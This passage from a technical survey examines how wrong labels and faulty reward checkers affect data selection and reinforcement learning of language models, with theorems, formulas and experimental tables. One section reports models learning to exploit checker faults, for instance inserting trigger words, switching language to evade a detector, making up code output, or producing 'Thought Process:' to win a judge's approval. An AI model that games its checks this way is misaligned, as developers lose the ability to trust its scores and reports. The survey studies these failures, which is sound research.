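| Easy, correct label | 0.04, 0.05, 0.06 | 0.0001 | 0.05 |

Rank variance and total rank variance are both low when an image is hard for all the networks. If one network happens to fit an image's wrong label, rank variance places that image above the useful boundary image, but total rank variance does not.

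Horváth and colleagues prove a theorem about any such score, for data in which a share *ε* of the labels is wrong. Its first part concerns a system that draws examples in proportion to their scores:

share of draws with wrong labels = *ε* × (average score of mislabelled examples / average score of all examples)

If mislabelled examples score above average, the system will draw them more often than random selection would.

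The second part covers keeping only the highest-scoring fraction *α* of the data. Let *A* be the probability that a randomly chosen mislabelled example scores higher than a randomly chosen correctly labelled one. If *A* is at least 1 − *α*(1 − *α*), the share of wrong labels among the kept examples is at least as large as in a random selection. If *A* is at most *α*(1 − *α*), the share is no larger than in a random selection. For a developer who keeps a quarter of the data, these limits are 0.8125 and 0.1875.

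To test this, Horváth and colleagues gave wrong labels to a quarter of the CIFAR-10 images, choosing those that caused the largest updates in another network. *A* was 0.93 when they ranked images by one network's loss and 0.98 when they used the average loss of all three, so neither rule could do better than random selection. *A* was 0.25 for rank variance, between the two limits, and 0.18 for total rank variance, just inside the safe range.

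The next table shows the accuracy of a network trained on the quarter of the images that each rule kept. EL2N is a standard measure of the size of a network's error, and AUM favours images whose given label the network scores well above the other labels throughout training.

| Rule for keeping images | All labels correct | 10% wrong, at random | 25% wrong, on high-update images | Wrong labels among kept images (25% case) |
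|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 87.8% | 81.8% | 74.7% | 25% |
| Largest error (EL2N) | 83.6% | 27.5% | 9.4% | 87% |
| Best-fitting label (AUM) | 80.6% | 82.9% | 79.7% | 0.1% |
| Rank variance | 87.3% | 86.0% | 81.9% | 7% |
| Total rank variance | 86.4% | 87.1% | 85.9% | 4% |

Keeping the images with the largest errors worked very badly, even with 10% of the labels wrong. Keeping the fewest wrong labels did not produce the best network either. AUM kept almost no wrong labels but trained a worse network than total rank variance, because it kept mostly easy images. When Horváth and colleagues selected images with DivideMix's low-loss test, only 0.05% of the selected labels were wrong, and the network's accuracy was 77.4%.

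Rank variance was the better score for drawing examples repeatedly from the full dataset. In the 25% case, it raised accuracy from 74.9% with random draws to 84.5% and cut the share of wrong labels that the network learned to reproduce from 94% to 15%. The system gives rarely drawn examples more weight when they are drawn, so the average update does not change. Horváth and colleagues suspect that wrong labels come up too rarely for the network to memorise them before training ends. The full DivideMix method reached a similar 84.8% but took 4.8 times as long. With all labels correct, rank variance lowered accuracy from 93.7% to 92.5%.

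The advantage was smaller on labels that people had got wrong. In a version of CIFAR-10 where people had mislabelled 40% of the images, keeping images by AUM gave 76.9%, compared with 71.4% for rank variance and 66.8% for total rank variance. On Food-101, a set of food photographs whose labels are often ambiguous, rank variance did no better than random selection.

Both scores also discard correctly labelled images that are hard for every network, such as those Guo found in ImageNet. Comparing ranks would not separate these images from mislabelled ones. An exact check of the answer, where one exists, would, because it does not depend on which images are hard for the models.

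The theorem assumes that fewer than half of the labels are wrong. When exactly half were wrong, rank variance did worse than random selection, though total rank variance still beat random selection by 7.5 points. In a loop that collects only failures, more than half of the collected labels can be wrong once the model is accurate enough. Developers using these scores should therefore rank all candidates before picking out the failures.

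## Experiments with deliberately wrong labels and faulty checkers

The harm done by wrong labels is hard to measure in a working augmentation loop, because nobody knows all the true labels and the examples change as the model changes. Researchers therefore take data whose labels they trust, corrupt a known share of the labels, and compare training with and without the errors. The results range from almost no effect to complete failure, largely because the experiments introduced different kinds of error.

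### Random errors in supervised learning

Image classifiers can tolerate many randomly wrong labels. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (2017), networks trained on the MNIST digits still scored above 90% when label accuracy was only one percentage point above chance. With ten digits, that means about 11% of the labels were right. Each of the nine wrong digits made up only about 9.9% of the labels, so the most common label for images of each digit was still the right one.

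The wrong labels mostly cancel out, but the remaining signal is weak, so the network needs many images to learn it. Among 100 pictures of a seven, about 11 would have the label "7" and about 10 would have each of the other labels, a difference that chance could easily reverse. Among 10,000, the counts would be about 1,100 and 989. The study accordingly found that noisier labels require a larger training set.

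Labeling errors cancel out only if they are scattered. Suppose annotators label every seven with a crossbar as a "1". Wrong labels may be a tiny share of the dataset, but the most common label for those images is wrong, and more data labeled the same way reinforces the error. Errors concentrated on hard inputs can have the same effect, and an adversarial loop is designed to produce hard inputs.

Networks fit correct labels before wrong ones, as DivideMix assumes, so even random errors do more harm late in training. When *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels* (2020) flipped 40% of the CIFAR-10 labels at random, the network at first predicted the true class for many of the mislabelled images. Stopping early can therefore limit the damage, but a loop that replays the same stored failures for many rounds gives the network time to memorise any wrong labels among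 them.

### A formula for an unreliable checker

In reinforcement learning, suppose the checker accepts wrong answers at rate *a* and rejects correct ones at rate *b*, and a share *c* of the model's attempts are correct. Correct attempts earn a reward with probability 1 − *b* and wrong ones with probability *a*, so

expected reward = (1 − *b*)*c* + *a*(1 − *c*) = *a* + (1 − *a* − *b*)*c*

With *a* = 0.2 and *b* = 0.1, the expected reward is 0.2 + 0.7*c*. If the model improves from 40% to 50% correct, its expected reward rises by 0.07 instead of 0.10. Training still favours correct answers, but less strongly. If *a* + *b* equals 1, the expected reward does not depend on correctness, and if the sum exceeds 1, wrong answers receive a higher expected reward than correct ones.

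Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, write *J* for 1 − *a* − *b* and work out its effect under group-relative scoring. Subtracting the group's average reward removes the constant *a*. Dividing by the standard deviation *σ* then gives, for large groups,

average advantage of correct attempts − average advantage of wrong attempts = *J*/*σ*

In the simplest case, with one kind of correct answer and one kind of wrong answer, the share of wrong answers *p* changes at the rate

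−*η* (*J*/*σ*) *p*²(1 − *p*)²

where *η* is the learning rate. If *J* is positive, *p* keeps falling towards zero, so noise slows training without changing where it ends. Rad and colleagues estimate that training takes about twice as many steps when *J* is 0.5. If *J* is negative, the model gets steadily worse.

One experiment trained Qwen2.5-3B, a model with three billion parameters, on about 10,000 Python problems while randomly reversing the verdicts of the unit tests. Before this training, the model solved about 12.8% of the validation problems on the first attempt.

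| Wrong answers accepted (*a*) | Correct answers rejected (*b*) | *J* | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 13.4% |
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.2% |

Learning changed direction where the formula predicts. But training stopped after 1,410 steps, when every noisy run was still behind the clean one, so the experiment does not show that the noisy runs would have caught up.

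Accepting wrong answers did more harm than rejecting correct ones at the same *J*, and the standard deviation of the rewards, *σ*, can explain this. When most attempts are wrong, a checker that accepts 70% of the wrong ones gives out many undeserved rewards, which raises *σ*. With eight attempts per group and an accuracy of 12.8%, the average advantage of correct attempts over wrong ones would be about 0.75 with the checker that rejects correct answers and 0.60 with the one that accepts wrong answers.

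Noise can also lower the final accuracy. Many developers add a penalty for moving too far from the original model, and Rad and colleagues show that training then settles where the weakened reward balances the penalty. El Mansouri and colleagues used such a penalty and a fixed number of passes through the data in an experiment described in *Checking the Checkers*. Random errors lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model.

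### Correcting for known error rates

A developer who knows *a* and *b* can reverse the formula by replacing each reward *r* with (*r* − *a*)/(1 − *a* − *b*), which makes the average equal to *c* again. *Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Yet Noisy Rewards Under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) proposes this correction and a second one that needs only *b*. The first must be applied after group-relative scoring, because that scoring subtracts the average and divides by the standard deviation, which would cancel a correction made earlier. The first correction also magnifies random variation when *J* is small.

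*Checking the Checkers* reports that the second correction raised a score from 20.4 to 31.2 with a checker made to reject certain answer formats. With real checkers, the gain was only 1.2 to 2.8 points.

Average error rates can also hide large differences between problems. In the same survey, a checker working without stored answers rejected 0.6% of correct answers to the easiest quarter of problems and 49% of those to the hardest quarter. As the models writing the answers became stronger, the share of wrong answers it accepted rose from 32% to 83%. If a checker rejected 49% of correct answers and accepted 83% of wrong ones on some set of problems, its *J* there would be −0.32, and training on those problems would make the model worse even if the average error rates looked safe.

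### Errors that the model can learn to trigger

The formula treats *a* and *b* as fixed. If the checker's mistakes depend on something the model can control, the model can earn more reward by increasing *a* instead of *c*. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested this on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, where a computer can verify every answer. They trained Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B for 500 steps with a range of faulty checkers.

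| Checker's fault | Effect on true accuracy |
|---|---|
| Reverses some verdicts at random | Slower improvement |
| Rejects correct answers in a common format | Slower improvement |
| Rejects all answers written in English | Much slower improvement |
| Accepts answers within a fixed distance of the correct one | Stops improving early |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | Stops improving at 64.3% |
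| Accepts any answer containing "python" | Falls to 0.6% |

With an exact checker, accuracy reached 85.6%. The formula failed in opposite ways in the two extreme cases. The checker that rejected English initially rejected nearly every correct answer, so *J* was close to zero and the formula predicted that the model would learn almost nothing. But Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, OLMo inserted repetitive words that misled the language detector, and both then received useful rewards. The "python" checker made few mistakes at first, so *J* was high, but its mistakes became more common as training rewarded the answers that triggered them.

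The two trigger words had different effects because they came with different behaviour. "Certainly" usually introduced a normal, mostly correct calculation. With "python", the model wrote code that it could not run and then made up the output. Before training, Egashira and colleagues measured whether answers containing a phrase were more or less likely than others to be correct. Rewarding a common phrase from mostly wrong answers made accuracy collapse, while rewarding one from mostly correct answers made it level off. Rare phrases from wrong answers usually disappeared before they could reduce accuracy.

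When the checker accepted answers that were slightly too high as well as ones that were slightly too low, accuracy levelled off. When it accepted errors in only one direction, it made fewer mistakes at the start, but the final result was worse because training steadily pushed the model's answers in that direction.

Real checkers have similar weaknesses. In one run reported in *Checking the Checkers*, a language model served as the judge, and 94% of the target model's answers turned into the words "Thought Process:", which the judge tended to accept. In another experiment, 5 of 10 runs collapsed, mostly because the judge accepted empty answers. But in a third experiment, incomplete unit tests did little harm. They raised the training reward by 8.4 points without changing accuracy on separate tests, and the model did not learn to exploit them further over 800 steps.

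### Gains from random and wrong rewards

Some models have improved even when the rewards carried no information about correctness. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, with several kinds of reward. Its accuracy on the MATH-500 test was 49.4% before training.

| Reward | Gain on MATH-500 (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| For matching the correct answer | 29.1 |
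| For matching the model's own majority vote | 27.1 |
| For matching a wrong answer that the model had produced | 24.1 |
| At random, half of the time | 21.4 |
| For putting any answer in a box | 13.8 |

Llama and OLMo2 models gained little or got worse with random or wrong rewards. On AIME 2025, a competition published after the models' training data ended, rewards other than the correct ones changed the Qwen model's score by −0.4 to +4.5 points. The large gains therefore depended on both the model and the test.

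Shao and colleagues attribute much of the gain to the model's existing tendency to write Python code in its answers. Before training, it did so in 65% of answers, although it could not run the code. Those answers were correct 61% of the time, compared with 28% for the rest. Most of the rewards, including the random ones, raised the share of answers with code to about 90% or more. Making the model begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its accuracy to 64.4% without any training, while the same sentence lowered Llama3.1-8B-Instruct's accuracy from 36.8% to 15.2%.

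This supports an objection by Chandak, Goel and Prabhu, who argue that a training method should at least outperform better prompting before anyone claims it improves reasoning. Better prompting could achieve more than two thirds of the 21.4-point gain from random rewards without reinforcement learning.

It is less clear why random rewards would strengthen one habit over another, since on average they favour neither. The revised paper by Shao and colleagues attributes this to clipping, a safeguard that limits how much one update can change the probability of each token. They show that clipping makes the average update favour outputs that were already likely. Without clipping, some runs improved and others got worse by chance. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes this explanation. According to *Checking the Checkers*, it finds the effect of clipping too small to explain the gains,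 which it also observed in models outside the Qwen family.

Another explanation is that the models had memorised the test. When Wu and colleagues showed Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it completed 54.6% of them word for word or nearly so, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. Only correct rewards gave stable gains on problems the model could not have seen. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) likewise argues that training with spurious rewards activates memorised answers.

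Memorised problems cannot be the whole explanation. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained a version of OLMo-2 with random rewards on random tokens in place of maths problems. When the prompts kept the instruction to solve a maths problem, the model's accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5% in 500 steps. The data contained no mathematics to learn or remember, so training must have drawn out an ability the model already had. A developer who tests a loop only on such a model could see scores rise even if every generated label were wrong.

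### Rechecking the supposedly wrong labels

Some of the labels used as wrong answers in *Spurious Rewards* were correct. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, read 20 of them and found that 8 were correct. Some problems had several valid answers but only one stored, and in other cases the checking software had marked a correct answer wrong because it was written in a different form. Zhu and Kang had GPT-5 Pro list every correct answer to each problem, compared the labels with these lists, and removed 16.4% of the labels. They found no correct labels in a final sample of 100.

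Qwen2.5-Math-7B was then trained on the remaining 12,769 problems, all with wrong labels. It scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 than when trained on correct labels, and 8.5 to 10.0 points lower on two groups of competition problems. The corresponding gap in *Spurious Rewards* was 5.0 points, so the hidden correct labels probably explain part of the earlier result.

After training on its own mistakes, the model solved more problems than the untrained version when each had one attempt per problem. The gain was about the same as when the model was rewarded only for using the right format. But when both had several attempts, the untrained model solved up to 6.1 percentage points more problems. The training had made the model more consistent but narrowed the range of problems it could solve.

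Using random integers as answer keys did more harm than using the model's own wrong answers, leaving accuracy 6.7 to 27.8 points below the untrained model's. Most of the random keys probably matched none of the model's attempts and had no effect. But if just one of 16 attempts matches, it gets an advantage of +3.87, so training may strongly reinforce occasional chance matches.

Zhu and Kang also studied human errors in BIRD, a dataset for turning questions into database queries. Of the 600 examples they took, 372 (62%) needed correcting. Five models with 32 billion to 685 billion parameters scored 5.7 to 12.1 points higher after training on the corrected set. Relabelling search data had brought gains of only about a point, but far fewer of those labels were wrong. A method that corrects for noisy rewards did not reliably help on BIRD, probably because it assumes the errors are unrelated to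 the question.

### Why the experiments disagree

The next table compares the main results. *Checking the Checkers* is the source for the result for individual attempts and for the results of Lv and colleagues, who reversed every reward on some problems. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) used programming problems and reversed the rewards for whole groups of attempts. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) replaced correct answers with the model's most common wrong answer.

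| Experiment | Model | Errors | Result compared with clean training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lv and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | Rewards reversed on 40% of problems | 3.8 points lower (72.0% against 75.9%) |
| Lv and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | Rewards reversed on 30% of problems | Collapse |
| *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* | Qwen3 8B | 20% of groups reversed | Within 1 point |
| *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* | Qwen3 8B | 30% of groups reversed | 2.0 points lower |
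| The same study | Not specified here | 10% of individual attempts reversed | 3.0 to 4.7 points lower |
| *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* | Qwen, on mathematics | Up to 70% wrong keys | Little loss |
| *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* | Llama | 50% wrong keys | Clear loss |
| Zhu and Kang | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 10% wrong keys | 1.5 points lower |
| Zhu and Kang | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 100% wrong keys | 9.8 points lower |

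Researchers have drawn different conclusions from similar losses. Lv and colleagues lost 3.8 points with 40% noise and described training as robust. Zhu and Kang lost a little over 3 points on MATH-500 with 50% noise, using the best of several methods, and called noisy data destructive. The small losses are also uncertain. For the run with 20% of groups reversed, the 95% interval extends from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

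The kind of error also matters. With a wrong answer key, *b* is 1 and *J* equals −*a*, where *a* is the share of wrong attempts that match the key. *J* is zero if no attempt matches the key, and −0.8 for the octagon problem when four of the five wrong attempts match. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (2026) calls a wrong label "active" if the model can produce it and "inactive" if it cannot. Zhu and Kang took their wrong labels from the model's own mistakes, so most were active. The model's average reward was 149% higher on these labels than on correct ones.

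Reversing whole groups has a different effect from reversing individual attempts, probably because of problems that the model always solves or always fails. If all eight rewards are the same, reversing all of them still produces no update. If each reward instead has a 10% chance of being reversed, at least one of the eight will change 57% of the time, and the model is then trained on differences in reward between attempts that were all correct or all wrong.

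The effect of wrong labels depends on the model and the task as well as the kind of error. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* also used the model's own mistakes as wrong labels and found that Qwen could tolerate many of them, but the same noise did more damage to Llama, and to Qwen on graph problems. The noise did the most damage to the models that learned their training problems fastest, and Llama fitted wrong labels almost as quickly as correct ones. Of the 46 studies in *Checking the Checkers* that train a model, 44 use a Qwen model, so the published results may make training look more tolerant of noise than it generally is.

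### Many rounds with an imperfect checker

Retraining a model on its own output can make it steadily worse, which researchers call model collapse. *Beyond Model Collapse* (2024) argues that selecting the generated data with a checker can prevent this. If the model reproduces the mix of right and wrong answers that the checker accepted in the previous round, the checker multiplies the odds of a wrong label by *a*/(1 − *b*) every round. Selection should therefore work when this factor is below 1.

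With *a* = 0.2 and *b* = 0.1, the odds that an answer is wrong fall by a factor of 4.5 each round. If 40% of the answers are wrong at first, 13% are wrong after one round, 3% after two and 0.7% after three. The odds fall whenever *a* + *b* < 1.

A biased checker can meet this condition at first and fail it later. Suppose 60% of the answers are correct, and the checker accepts 90% of those. Another 38% contain mistakes that it accepts 10% of the time, and the remaining 2% contain one particular mistake that it always accepts.

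| Rounds completed | Correct | Mistakes usually caught | Mistake always accepted | Checker's current *a* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.0% | 38.0% | 2.0% | 0.15 |
| 1 | 90.3% | 6.4% | 3.3% | 0.41 |
| 3 | 95.5% | 0.1% | 4.4% | 0.98 |
| 10 | 91.3% | 0% | 8.7% | 1.00 |
| 30 | 56.0% | 0% | 44.0% | 1.00 |

The checker's error rate changes even though its rules stay the same, because each round removes the mistakes it can detect, leaving one that it always misses. Accuracy rises for three rounds and then falls, but a developer who measured the checker only at the start would expect accuracy to keep rising. Fresh data from outside the loop would slow the decline. A real model also does not copy its training data this exactly.

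When a model supplies its own rewards over a long run, those rewards can also become less accurate, as R-Zero's labels did from round to round. *Checking the Checkers* describes a majority-vote run in which the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within 260 steps while the average reward kept rising. In that experiment, every type of self-supplied reward led to collapse by about 1,000 steps, even under the most stable settings.

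A small amount of outside checking can prevent much of the harm from wrong labels. When a system accepted a majority answer only with a proof in Lean, three models had about the same average scores as they did with known correct answers (35.40 against 35.56 for one of them). In another experiment, providing correct labels for 20% of the problems prevented collapse if the researchers chose the problems carefully, but not if they chose them at random. Even a tool whose approvals were right only 25% to 39% of the time improved on plain majority voting when it was used to adjust the weight of each vote, though using it to discard answers made the results worse.

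Egashira and colleagues tried using an exact checker only some of the time. When a faulty checker had made accuracy level off, using the exact checker on one step in ten restored most of the progress. To prevent the "python" collapse, they needed it every second step. In most cases, the model kept using the phrases that the faulty checker rewarded, but learned to combine them with correct answers.
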